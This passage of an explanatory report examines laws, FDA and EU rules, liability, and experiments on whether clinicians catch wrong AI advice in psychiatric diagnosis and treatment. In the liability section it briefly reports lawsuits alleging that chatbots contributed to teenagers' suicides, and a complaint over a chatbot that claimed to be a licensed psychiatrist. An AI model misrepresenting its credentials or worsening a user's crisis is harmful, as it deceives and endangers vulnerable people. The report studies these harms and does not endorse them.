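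The Act is stricter about treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations, for which it requires human-in-the-loop review in the strict sense. It bans AI from generating them "without review and approval by the licensed professional", which implies that AI may draft them if the professional reviews and approves them.

In Illinois, AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states, even with a therapist's approval. Therapeutic communication goes far beyond diagnosis and treatment and includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. If Maria lived there, her therapist probably couldn't give her the coach that writes to her between visits, even if the therapist read every alert and transcript.

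The ban on detecting mental states is harder to apply because the Act doesn't define the phrase. Software that labels a client anxious based on her voice seems clearly illegal. A program that estimates the chance of a suicide attempt from old health records may be allowed because it predicts an event rather than a state of mind, but a regulator could disagree.

The consent rule applies when a therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI for supplementary support. The client must first receive written notice that AI will be involved and what it is for, then agree in writing, and can withdraw consent later. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up window doesn't count as consent. Maria's therapist would need her consent to use an ambient scribe, but not to use software that drafts a treatment plan from her questionnaire, because nobody recorded a session.

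After a hearing, the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can fine a person or company up to $10,000 per violation, with the amount depending on the harm done and the circumstances. The Act gives clients no right to sue, though they could still bring an ordinary malpractice claim.

The Act's definition of a licensed professional includes psychologists, social workers, counselors and advanced practice psychiatric nurses but excludes physicians, which leaves a large gap for psychiatric care. A psychologist in Chicago who lets software issue treatment plans they haven't read breaks the law, but a psychiatrist who does the same probably does not. Read literally, the rule that only licensed professionals may conduct therapy would also bar psychiatrists from offering it, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

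The Act also doesn't define "review" or "approval". It sets no minimum review time and doesn't require therapists to be trained in how a tool fails or to record the drafts they reject. A therapist who approved forty plans an hour would appear to satisfy the clause, though they might lose a malpractice case. For therapy notes, the Act makes the therapist responsible but doesn't expressly require them to read the draft.

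### Other states

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since July 2025, covers psychiatrists by name and is stricter. Mental health providers may not use AI "in connection with" care they give directly to a patient, but they may use it for administrative work, including scheduling, billing and organizing session notes. On its face, a Nevada psychiatrist may not use diagnostic software in direct care, even if the psychiatrist reviews its suggestions.

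Nevada has stricter rules than Illinois on notes. A provider must "independently review the accuracy" of anything AI compiles, summarizes or generates for billing or session notes. The statute doesn't define "independently", but the word suggests comparing the draft with something else, such as a recording or the clinician's own memory, rather than just rereading it to see whether it makes sense.

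A Nevada provider who breaks these rules faces discipline from their licensing board. Companies face civil penalties of up to $15,000 per violation if they present an AI as a therapist or psychiatrist, or offer one specifically programmed to provide mental health care.

Utah allows mental health chatbots and relies mainly on disclosure. Under the Utah Code's *Disclosure requirements* (2026), suppliers must tell users clearly that the chatbot is an AI. According to Moen, the chatbot must disclose this before first use, when a user returns after seven days away and whenever someone asks. Suppliers may not sell what users type or use it to target advertising, and the state can fine them up to $2,500 per violation. A supplier that files a safety policy with the state gains a legal defense. No therapist has to approve the chatbot's replies. Under separate pilot agreements with Utah, AI issues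 some prescriptions with physician review that loosens in stages.

Colorado's rules fall between Nevada's and Utah's. Sheppard's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI* (2026) describes the state's law, which took effect on August 12, 2026. Therapists may use AI for notes and intake questionnaires if they take responsibility for reviewing all its output, and they must approve any treatment plan. AI may communicate therapeutically with a client only if the provider takes part in real time. A therapist could therefore bring a chatbot into a session with Maria, but could not leave her alone with it on Saturday night. The law exempts some wellness tools and federally authorized behavioral health technologies if they carry a clear disclaimer.

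New York regulates AI companions rather than therapy. Since November 5, 2025, companies that offer AI companions in the state have had to remind users repeatedly that they are not talking to a human. They must also detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and refer that user to a crisis service, as Pluribus News reported when the governor signed the rules. A referral is weaker than the escalation in Maria's care, because no clinician has to learn what happened. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* describes a further law, signed in October 2026 and effective January 1, 2027, that restricts how companion chatbots behave with minors.

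New York also has a therapy bill that closely follows Illinois's, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8484* (2025). It reached its third reading in the Senate in May 2026, but it is not on Moen's October list of therapy laws in force.

California's SB 903 would have required licensed professionals to approve AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans, emotion detection and triage decisions in psychotherapy. Supporters said it kept clinicians involved in care. Opponents said it would make clinicians repeatedly sign off on routine activity. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026, objecting, among other things, that even routine screening results would need direct approval. The bill's author plans to reintroduce it.

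Newsom signed a looser measure, AB 1979, on the same day. From January 2027, clinics and hospitals must take "reasonable steps" to preserve a clinician's ability to exercise independent judgment when AI informs care, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). They also may not let AI independently perform work that requires a license. Unlike Illinois's law, this puts a duty on the institution as well as the individual. A regulator could decide that reasonable steps include giving clinicians enough time to read the AI's output, although the requirement as Sheppard describes it doesn't specify how much time.

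### Decision support and the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. But the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The exemption depends on whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning.

Software counts as "non-device" decision support, which the FDA does not regulate as a medical device, if it meets four criteria. It must not analyze medical images or certain kinds of signal, such as a heart tracing. It must display or analyze medical information. It must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Its maker must also intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily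 on the recommendation (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

The FDA's current guidance dates from January 29, 2026, and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that makers disclose the software's intended use, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs, and, in plain language, how they developed and validated the algorithm. The FDA will also consider how automated the software is and whether the decision is urgent, according to an analysis in The National Law Review.

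A program that suggests depression and lists the answers and diagnostic criteria behind the suggestion would have a fair chance of qualifying. A program that shows a nurse in a crowded emergency department a "high risk" alert without reasons would be much less likely to qualify.

The test depends on what the maker intends clinicians to be able to do. None of the four criteria requires evidence that clinicians read the explanation or catch mistakes when they do. In effect, the clinician's check replaces the agency's, so if clinicians only skim the explanation, patients may not be protected by either check.

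Chatbots that treat patients directly can't use this exemption, because it covers only software for health professionals. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on November 6, 2025, to discuss such products. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines them as digital products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, including those that improve access to professionals. The committee did not cover general-purpose chatbots, even though many people use them for support.

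ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025) reports that members of an FDA advisory committee saw promise in generative AI but worried about people's susceptibility to what it tells them, the difficulty of monitoring suicidal thoughts, and the effects of long-term use. Psychiatric Times' *FDA Committee Meets on Generative AI Digital Mental Health Devices* (2025) lists the involvement of healthcare providers among the main issues. The committee only advises the agency, so the meeting created no duty to have a clinician in the loop. Most AI mental health tools on the market are also outside FDA regulation, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use*.

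### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has a much more detailed rule on oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI that is a medical device, or part of one, and needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into this group. AI for triage in emergency care is also high-risk.

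Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires makers to enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system, particularly when it makes recommendations for a human to act on.

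Article 14 is unusual for a law because it addresses the possibility that the reviewer may contribute to the problem. But making reviewers aware of this risk is a weak remedy, and the article doesn't specify a test in which clinicians receive wrong suggestions and the maker counts how many they reject.

Article 26 requires hospitals and clinics that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include time, but the Act sets no minimum. They must also keep the system's automatically generated logs, which may record what the AI recommended but not why a clinician rejected it.

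| Rule | What review it requires | Time | Training | Record of overrides | Proof that review works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 1806 | Approval of treatment plans and recommendations; review of progress data | No | No | No | No |
| Nevada AB 406 | Accuracy of AI-generated session notes and billing | No | No | No | No |
| FDA exemption | None, but the software must make review possible | Urgency counts in FDA's assessment | No | No | No |
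| EU AI Act | Effective oversight of high-risk systems | "Support", with no minimum | Yes | Automatic logs, but not reasons | No set test |

Article 14 does not yet bind AI in medical devices. The 2024 text set a starting date of August 2027 for these products and August 2026 for uses such as emergency triage. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates, to August 2028 at the latest for medical devices and December 2027 at the latest for uses such as triage. A hospital with psychiatric decision support therefore has until at least August 2027. The original date for triage tools has passed, so whether Article 14 already applies to them depends on the postponement.

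### What professional bodies tell clinicians

Professional guidance is broader than the state laws, but it relies mostly on individual clinicians to apply it. The American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance for psychologists in health care says that AI should add to human decision-making rather than replace it. It tells psychologists to be open with clients about AI and to evaluate its output critically. Psychologists remain responsible for the final decision.

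In 2023, the American Psychiatric Association similarly told psychiatrists to check AI output for accuracy before putting it in a medical record or otherwise relying on it, and warned that they could be liable if a decision based on AI harmed a patient. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, holds them responsible for the decisions they make when using AI and expects them to work within their competence.

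This is sound advice for a psychiatrist who controls their own schedule. Others may have to choose between following it and meeting their employer's caseload target, and a professional association can't order a hospital to lower that target. None of the three bodies requires its members to prove that they catch an AI's errors, or tells them how long a proper check takes.

### Who may be liable for a reviewed output

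Suppose the software suggests that Maria has depression. Her psychiatrist accepts the suggestion without asking about past elation and prescribes an antidepressant. Maria becomes manic and spends her savings. In the United States, she might have claims against the psychiatrist, the clinic and the software company.

Maria's claim against the psychiatrist would be for malpractice. She would have to prove that the psychiatrist fell below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent colleague would have done, and that this caused her harm. The main dispute would probably be whether a competent psychiatrist would have asked about earlier manic episodes before prescribing. Pointing to the software's finding of depression would be a poor defense, because psychiatrists had to ask about past mania long before they had the software.

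Overriding the AI doesn't protect a clinician either. If the software had correctly warned of bipolar disorder and the psychiatrist had dismissed the warning, Maria's lawyer would show it to the jury. Clinicians who fear this may follow the AI even when they doubt it, which weakens the independent judgment the rules are supposed to preserve.

The clinic is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It may also be at fault itself, for example if it bought a poorly tested tool, never trained anyone to use it, or scheduled forty reviews an hour. In a claim over the clinic's own fault, a court would consider the conditions of the review, which it might dismiss as an excuse if only the psychiatrist were sued.

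A claim against the software company would probably allege a defective design or an inadequate warning. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product in such claims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from December 9, 2026 onward, treats software as a product.

The company might also argue that the psychiatrist's failure to override the suggestion was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between the company's mistake and the harm. Having a human in the loop could strengthen this argument, especially if the company's contract and screens state that the clinician makes every final decision. The contract between the hospital and the company may also determine who ultimately pays.

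The June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would have stopped anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed decision support from arguing that a clinician's failure to override it was a superseding cause of the harm. They could still have presented evidence that the clinician shared the fault. California already bars the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

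The same bill would have forbidden employers to retaliate against clinicians solely for overriding the AI or relying on it. Newsom vetoed it on September 30. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that he considered the "solely based on" standard impractical and thought the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical care. Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that California law leaves professional judgment with the clinician, but the protections for a clinician who disagrees with an algorithm did not become law.

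Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) warns that human review may give companies little legal protection if it is nominal, late or unable to change the AI's recommendation. The article also notes that Utah's pilot agreements do not shield anyone from malpractice claims or change the standard of care.

Courts have given little guidance on how to divide the blame. The legal scholars Michelle Mello and Neel Guha, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, found so few rulings on injuries from medical AI that they relied largon cases about older software. Holland & Knight describes more recent disputes over chatbots. In January 2026, the parties settled five lawsuits in which families alleged that chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and severe mental health crises, so there was no ruling on fault. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board filed a complaint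 over a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. No clinician had approved what the chatbots wrote in any of these cases, so they are little help in predicting what would happen to Maria's psychiatrist.

### The moral crumple zone

Such a psychiatrist may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

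One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane whose behavior they misunderstood. Investigators and reporters concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Elish acknowledges those mistakes but argues that automation had changed the pilots' job and left them poorly prepared to take over.

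A clinician who reviews AI output can end up in a similar position. Illinois gives the therapist "full responsibility" for the AI's output, but its law doesn't require employers to provide time for review or vendors to explain how the tool fails. The therapist might not have chosen the software. An early version of California's SB 903 tried to address this. According to the Legislature's analysis, it would have made clinicians responsible for ensuring that an AI tool complied with the law if their employer had not selected, provided or required it.

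In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared what 41 policies expect of people with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies assign to them. He also argued that the promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and for the algorithm's maker to avoid blame.

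Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the decision. Green's evidence came mostly from outside medicine, and psychiatrists might do better than the overseers he describes because they have years of training and can question the patient themselves. Applied to psychiatric software, though, his proposal would still require a hospital to test clinicians with the tool before relying on their review.

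The argument for naming a responsible clinician is that patients are worse off when nobody is responsible. A patient whose care goes wrong shouldn't have to work out which organization trained the model. A licensing board can question a psychiatrist, order further training or take away their license, but it has no such power over software. Psychiatrists who know they must answer for a decision also have a reason to read the model's output before they sign it.

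A committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which regulates therapists, discussed whether AB 2575's protection against retaliation went too far by shielding employees from professional accountability and placing all of it on the employer. Legislators then added a requirement that workers still meet the standard of care and exercise independent judgment.

This reply justifies holding the psychiatrist responsible for what a careful psychiatrist could have noticed, such as the missing question about elation, but it doesn't justify releasing everyone else from liability. If the clinic allowed ninety seconds for each review and the vendor knew that its software often missed bipolar disorder, Maria's psychiatrist could still be the person she calls first, while the clinic and the vendor pay for their share of the harm. Both would have a financial reason to give the next reviewer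 more time and a better tool.

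## Do clinicians catch wrong AI advice on diagnosis and treatment?

Maria's psychiatrist accepted a wrong diagnosis from software without asking the question that would have exposed the error. Researchers can't easily learn from ordinary practice how often clinicians do this, because nobody records which suggestions were wrong. They therefore give clinicians advice already known to be correct or wrong, usually about written cases, and compare their decisions. In these experiments, some clinicians follow wrong advice, and many ignore correct advice.

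### Choosing an antidepressant

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Most (195) worked in psychiatry, and a typical participant had prescribed antidepressants for ten years.

Each clinician worked through 17 short cases, which the researchers made from five patient descriptions by changing the names and ages. Every patient had already tried one common antidepressant without success and had a medical condition that made certain drugs less suitable. The clinicians chose a treatment unaided in five cases, and in the other twelve they saw a recommendation that appeared to come from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong.

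Five specialists in psychiatric drugs, with an average of 26 years in practice, decided what was right by rating 24 antidepressants for each patient. They rated each drug 1 if it was among the best choices, 0.5 if it was fair and 0 if it was among the worst, and the most common rating became the drug's score. Correct recommendations scored 1 and wrong ones scored 0. The figures below are average scores, so 0.357 doesn't mean clinicians were right 36 percent of the time.

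| What the clinicians saw | Average score of the drugs they chose |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| A correct recommendation | 0.384 |
| A wrong recommendation | 0.299 |
| A wrong recommendation, with a list of the patient features behind it | 0.262 |
| All recommendations, right and wrong | 0.356 |
| *For comparison: accepting every recommendation* | 0.667 |

Wrong advice made the clinicians' choices worse, an effect called automation bias. The mistakes were detectable. For example, the wrong recommendation for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure was venlafaxine, which is a less preferred choice for such patients under published guidelines. The case description mentioned the heart disease, and the screen also listed four other drugs that the panel considered reasonable.

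Correct advice improved scores only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Clinicians lost far more points by not following correct advice (under-reliance) than by following wrong advice (automation bias). They scored 0.384 on cases with correct advice and would have scored 1 if they had followed it every time. Averaged over all twelve cases with advice, that gap is about 0.41 points per case, compared with about 0.02 for the drop after wrong advice.

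That comparison favors the software. The researchers set its score of 0.667 by making one recommendation in three wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that any real system chooses antidepressants better than psychiatrists do. The clinicians also couldn't know which recommendations were correct, so to score 0.667 by following the software, they would have had to give a third of their patients a drug that the panel rated among the worst.

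The clinicians seem to have partly noticed the bad advice, since they rated wrong recommendations slightly less helpful than correct ones (3.40 against 3.52 out of 5). But their confidence in their own choices was almost the same whether the advice was right, wrong or absent, so a clinic couldn't have found the worse decisions by asking clinicians how confident they were.

Clinicians who said they knew more about machine learning followed its recommendations less often. Those who called themselves "not at all familiar" with it chose the recommended drug 34 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the "extremely familiar". The more familiar clinicians also tended to choose drugs that the panel scored lower, although they were more confident. They rated the recommendations as more useful even though they followed them less often. Familiarity was self-rated in an online survey that recruited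 through social media, so these results are weak evidence about what training in AI would do.

### Who decides which drug is right?

The unaided score of 0.357 could mean that psychiatrists often choose poorly, or that the panel's answers are a poor measure of a good choice. All five specialists on the panel worked in the northeastern United States, and another panel might have ranked the drugs differently.

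*Clinical decision support for pharmacologic management*, a study of an LLM's advice on depression that had resisted earlier treatment, compared the treatments chosen by two groups of clinicians with the ones experts had judged best. Community clinicians picked the best treatment in 12 of 91 cases (13 percent), and a separate group of experts picked it in 9 of 140 (6 percent). These patients are unusually hard to treat, so agreement may be better in ordinary depression. Still, if experts match other experts' first choice so rarely, missing that choice is weak evidence that a clinician has made a mistake.

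Patients may also have good reasons to want different drugs. *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, a pilot study of antidepressant choice, used a tool that shows each drug's chance of bringing remission beside its risks of weight gain, sexual dysfunction and fatigue. Someone who has to get up at five for work may accept a slightly lower chance of remission to avoid fatigue, and no panel can make that trade-off for them in advance.

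Patients' outcomes are also an imperfect reference standard, because they show only how a patient did on the drug that patient took. A patient who recovers on sertraline might have recovered just as quickly on bupropion.

This problem affects some results more than others. In the antidepressant experiment, the same panel scored clinicians' choices with wrong advice and with no advice, so the drop from 0.357 to 0.299 is more trustworthy than either number alone. Experts may also agree more readily about which treatments to avoid than about which is best. In the study of resistant depression, none of the LLM's choices were among the poor or contraindicated treatments. Testing whether reviewers catch drugs planted in the AI's advice that are plainly unsafe for the patient would therefore be fairer than asking them to match an expert's first choice.

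### Trainees and trained clinicians

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested decision-support software for recognizing autism in children. The software reads a child's records and underlines each sentence that seems to describe a DSM-5 criterion for autism. It then counts the criteria and suggests whether the child is autistic. Clinicians can see which sentences led to the suggestion and can make the software stricter or more lenient.

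The 21 participants were pediatric clinicians and trainees, and 11 of them had completed their medical training. Each read four real, anonymized cases, two with the software and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. They were right in 24 of 42 decisions with the software and 28 of 42 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The researchers deliberately included two cases in which the software was wrong. In those cases, trainees made the right decision in none of four decisions (0 percent), and trained clinicians did so in four of six (67 percent). If training made no difference and four of the ten decisions were right, all four would still have been made by trained clinicians about 7 percent of the time by chance.

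The decisions can be sorted in the same way as the invented reviewers' work earlier, into errors caught and errors added.

| | Trainees | Trained clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made with the software | 20 | 22 |
| Software wrong | 4 | 6 |
| Software wrong, clinician right | 0 | 4 |
| Software right, clinician wrong | 5 | 7 |
| Wrong after the clinician's decision | 9 | 9 |

The trained clinicians caught most of the software's errors but went wrong in 7 of the 16 cases where it was right. On these few cases, both they and the trainees did worse than the software they were reviewing. Accepting every suggestion would have left the trained clinicians with six wrong decisions instead of nine, and the trainees with four instead of nine. The trained clinicians did worse entirely because of under-reliance, meaning they rejected correct suggestions.

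Some of those "wrong" decisions may have been sensible. The study compared them with an expert's classification of each child as autistic or not, but the clinicians were deciding only whether to refer the child to a specialist. A cautious doctor may reasonably refer a child who turns out not to be autistic.

Clinicians can miss evidence even without misleading software. In one case, the researchers accidentally left a sentence in the records saying that the child, whom they called River, had autism. The software suggested that River did not. Four of the six clinicians who saw its suggestion made the wrong decision, as did three of the six who read the same records without the software.

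Clinicians' confidence was again a poor indicator of whether the software was right. On a scale from 0 to 2, it averaged 1.40 when the software was wrong and 1.31 when it was right.

In studies from other areas of medicine, wrong AI advice has also misled doctors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was incorrect. The review also covers a randomized trial in which flawed advice from an LLM misled physicians even though they had been trained to use AI. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or limited designs, which don't establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

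### When the AI contradicts a first opinion

Clinicians may be less likely to catch wrong AI advice when it agrees with their own first diagnosis. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students recommendations from a mock AI about assessing and triaging patients. Participants trusted and accepted the advice more when it matched their first diagnosis, and those who reported more expertise were more skeptical when it didn't.

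This skepticism protects patients when the clinician is right and the AI is wrong, but it can also lead clinicians to dismiss the AI when it detects something they missed. If Maria's psychiatrist had already settled on depression, they might have taken a warning about bipolar disorder for a malfunction.

Family doctors and internists, who treat a lot of depression, may defer to AI advice more easily. *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 420 of them in the United States. Each read about a patient with symptoms of depression or ADHD and judged whether she was a good candidate for an antidepressant or a referral for ADHD assessment. They then saw a recommendation from a fictional AI tool called MedAssist and made a final decision.

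Among physicians who first thought the patient a poor candidate, 67 percent changed their minds when the tool recommended treatment or referral. Some would have changed anyway, since 18 percent did so even when the tool agreed with them. Among those who first favored treatment or referral, 22 percent changed their minds when the tool recommended against it and 5 percent did when it agreed. Disagreement from the tool therefore raised the rate of switching by about 48 percentage points when it favored treatment or referral and by 17 points when it opposed them.

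The experiment had no correct answer, so it measures influence rather than error, and some of the physicians who switched may have improved their decision. The difference still matters for safety, because physicians would resist a tool that recommends too much treatment less than one that recommends too little. Ryan and colleagues suggest that physicians may fear blame for withholding something a computer has recommended. The next steps were also fairly low-risk, and physicians might resist more if the AI proposed detaining someone.

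Many of the physicians didn't recognize or didn't admit the tool's influence. In the group where 67 percent switched to treatment or referral, only 27 percent said they would have decided differently without the AI. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a second analysis of the same survey, found that physicians deciding about a prescription reported relying more on their own examination than those deciding about a referral, but the type of decision made no difference to how they actually decided. When hospitals ask clinicians how much they rely on AI, the answers may therefore reflect how clinicians see themselves more than how they behave.

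About 4 percent of the 10,000 physicians in the original sample took part, and they may have been more interested in AI than their colleagues.

When a clinician agrees with a wrong AI suggestion, the AI may have caused the mistake, or the clinician might have made it alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to separate these two possibilities in general medicine. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI listened to all of them and suggested diagnoses, but the physicians saw its suggestions in only some.

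When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for physicians who couldn't. So more than two-thirds of the agreement with wrong advice might have happened without the AI. The 17-point difference suggests some automation bias, but it was not statistically significant.

A psychiatric clinic could use the same method by running the software for some patients without showing clinicians its output. Without such a comparison, the clinic can't tell whether its clinicians copy the AI's mistakes or would make the same ones on their own. Training clinicians to resist the AI's advice could reduce copying, but it wouldn't help those who would have missed the diagnosis without the AI.

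### Does it matter that the advice comes from AI?

In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (2023), Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues gave 83 Canadian psychiatrists and residents the clinical notes from four visits by a fictional patient with depression. Each note came with a short summary and a treatment recommendation. All participants saw the same summaries and recommendations, but half believed that an AI had written them and half believed that the patient's own psychiatrist had.

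Participants rated summaries and correct treatment recommendations lower when they thought AI had written them. On a five-point scale, summaries averaged 3.07 when attributed to AI and 3.48 when attributed to a psychiatrist. Correct recommendations scored 3.13 and 3.61, respectively. The label made no significant difference to ratings of wrong recommendations, because participants disliked them regardless of who they thought had written them.

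This result is hopeful for human review in one respect, because participants rated wrong recommendations only 1.80 on average, compared with 3.37 for correct ones. One of the errors was advice to lower the dose of a drug that was helping. Psychiatrists know the relevant guidelines, and they had the full note.

Clinicians were less good at spotting faulty summaries than faulty recommendations. Faulty summaries scored 2.95 on average, against 3.60 for good ones. One left out the patient's side effects and serious problems in her life. Such omissions may be harder to notice than a bad recommendation because the summary can still read well.

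The lower ratings for correct AI advice could lead to under-reliance, but the participants never had to choose a treatment, and ratings may not predict choices. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians rated wrong advice as less helpful and still chose worse drugs after seeing it. The lower ratings may also reflect the supposed human author's knowledge of the patient rather than prejudice against AI. That author was her treating psychiatrist, who would know things about her that no software had seen, so it was reasonable to give that person's opinion more weight.

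### Why explanations don't solve the problem

In the experiments on psychiatric decisions, showing clinicians the reasons for a recommendation has not reliably prevented over-reliance. The FDA's exemption for decision support depends on the idea that such explanations guard against blind trust, since it requires that the software let professionals review the basis for its advice.

Jacobs and colleagues compared four versions of their recommendations. One gave no explanation, and another gave only the uninformative one that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. The third listed four features of the patient's history that had supposedly led to the prediction, and the fourth gave prescribing rules from experts, such as favoring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

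When the advice was wrong, clinicians scored an average of 0.298 with no explanation, 0.311 with the empty explanation, 0.262 with the list of features and 0.327 with the prescribing rules. Only the scores with the list of features were significantly below the unaided score of 0.357. The experiment doesn't prove that the list was worse than no explanation, but the list clearly didn't protect clinicians from the wrong advice.

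One possible reason is that a list of features gives the clinician four facts that seem to support the drug, without mentioning the heart condition that counts against it. The prescribing rules included reasons to avoid a drug as well as reasons to choose it, and they led to the highest score of the four, although the difference could be due to chance.

The autism software was even more transparent, because clinicians could trace its suggestion to individual sentences, but trainees still got every decision wrong when its suggestion was wrong. Underlining shows why the software counted a behavior, but not which behaviors it missed. To find those, the clinician has to read the whole record, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

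Telling physicians more about how a tool works did no better in the survey of 420 doctors, where some read a short description of MedAssist and others read a longer one. The longer description did not change their decisions. According to Kim and colleagues, it also did not change their confidence or their opinion of the tool's effectiveness.

In a *Nature Medicine* study outside psychiatry, primary care physicians and members of the public viewed images alongside AI advice. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that adding explanations could do more harm than good in some situations, perhaps because people found them too persuasive.

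Explanations can still be useful, because a clinician who wants to challenge a suggestion needs to know what it is based on. But a vendor that adds an explanation has not shown that clinicians will catch more errors.

### Is the reviewer better than the AI?

Laws that require a clinician to approve the AI's work assume that the clinician is the better judge. Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, compared the two on a basic psychiatric task, interviewing a patient and recording which symptoms are present.

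An actor trained to portray patients took part in three interviews, playing a person with depression, one with mania and one with schizophrenia. Ten LLMs read the transcripts, while 108 clinicians from three German hospitals watched the videos. They then marked each item on a standard list of 100 symptoms and signs as present, absent or impossible to assess from the interview. Three senior psychiatrists spent about three hours on each interview to agree on the reference answers.

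The two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched the reference on 72 percent of items. The clinicians averaged 68 percent, with individual scores ranging from 36 to 89 percent. GPT-5.1 scored slightly higher than the average clinician in all three interviews, but none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Overall, it scored higher than about 64 percent of the clinicians.

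The study covers only three interviews, and it provides little evidence about senior psychiatrists because most of the clinicians were early in their careers, with a median of three years in psychiatry. The researchers also picked the best of ten models after seeing their scores, which probably overstates that model's performance somewhat. On the other hand, they chose the models from a November 2025 ranking, and newer models released since then may perform better.

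The clinicians did better as a group than as individuals. Across the 300 ratings, their most common answer was correct 77 percent of the time (69 errors), compared with 72 percent for GPT-5.1 (84 errors). How a hospital's clinicians compare with the AI therefore depends on whether one junior doctor or several colleagues check its work.

Clinicians and the model also made different mistakes. Clinicians tended to decide that a symptom was present or absent when the interview gave too little information to tell. GPT-5.1 more often marked a symptom as impossible to assess when the experts had judged it absent. It did especially badly on nine signs that a rater has to see, such as restlessness or a lack of facial expression, and got none of them right in the schizophrenia interview.

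A clinician who is less accurate than the AI can still usefully check its advice if the two make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI is right in 72 of 100 cases and the clinician in 68. Both are right in 55 cases, only the AI is right in 17, only the clinician is right in 13, and both are wrong in 15. A clinician who always recognized who was right would get 85 cases right. One who always accepted the AI's answer would get 72, one who never changed their own answer would get 68, and one who tossed a coin at each disagreement would average 70.

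In this example, the review improves on the AI only if the clinician picks the right answer in more than 57 percent of disagreements. This requires knowing where the AI is weak, which is a slightly different skill from being good at diagnosis. The model works from a transcript, so a psychiatrist who had watched the interview could reasonably overrule it on facial expression while giving it more credit on what the patient said.

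Lenz and colleagues also reversed the roles, much as Levenson proposed when he asked whether clinicians need an AI in the loop. In a computer simulation, they paired clinicians' ratings, which disagreed on 35.5 percent of items, and let either GPT-5.1 or a board-certified clinician's rating settle each disagreement. GPT-5.1 was right more often for depression (69 percent to 63) and mania (71 to 68). The board-certified clinicians were right more often for schizophrenia (59 to 52), but only three of them had rated that interview. No clinician saw the AI's answer, so the simulation didn't test whether clinicians would be misled by it or ignore it.

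### What LLMs recommend to clinicians

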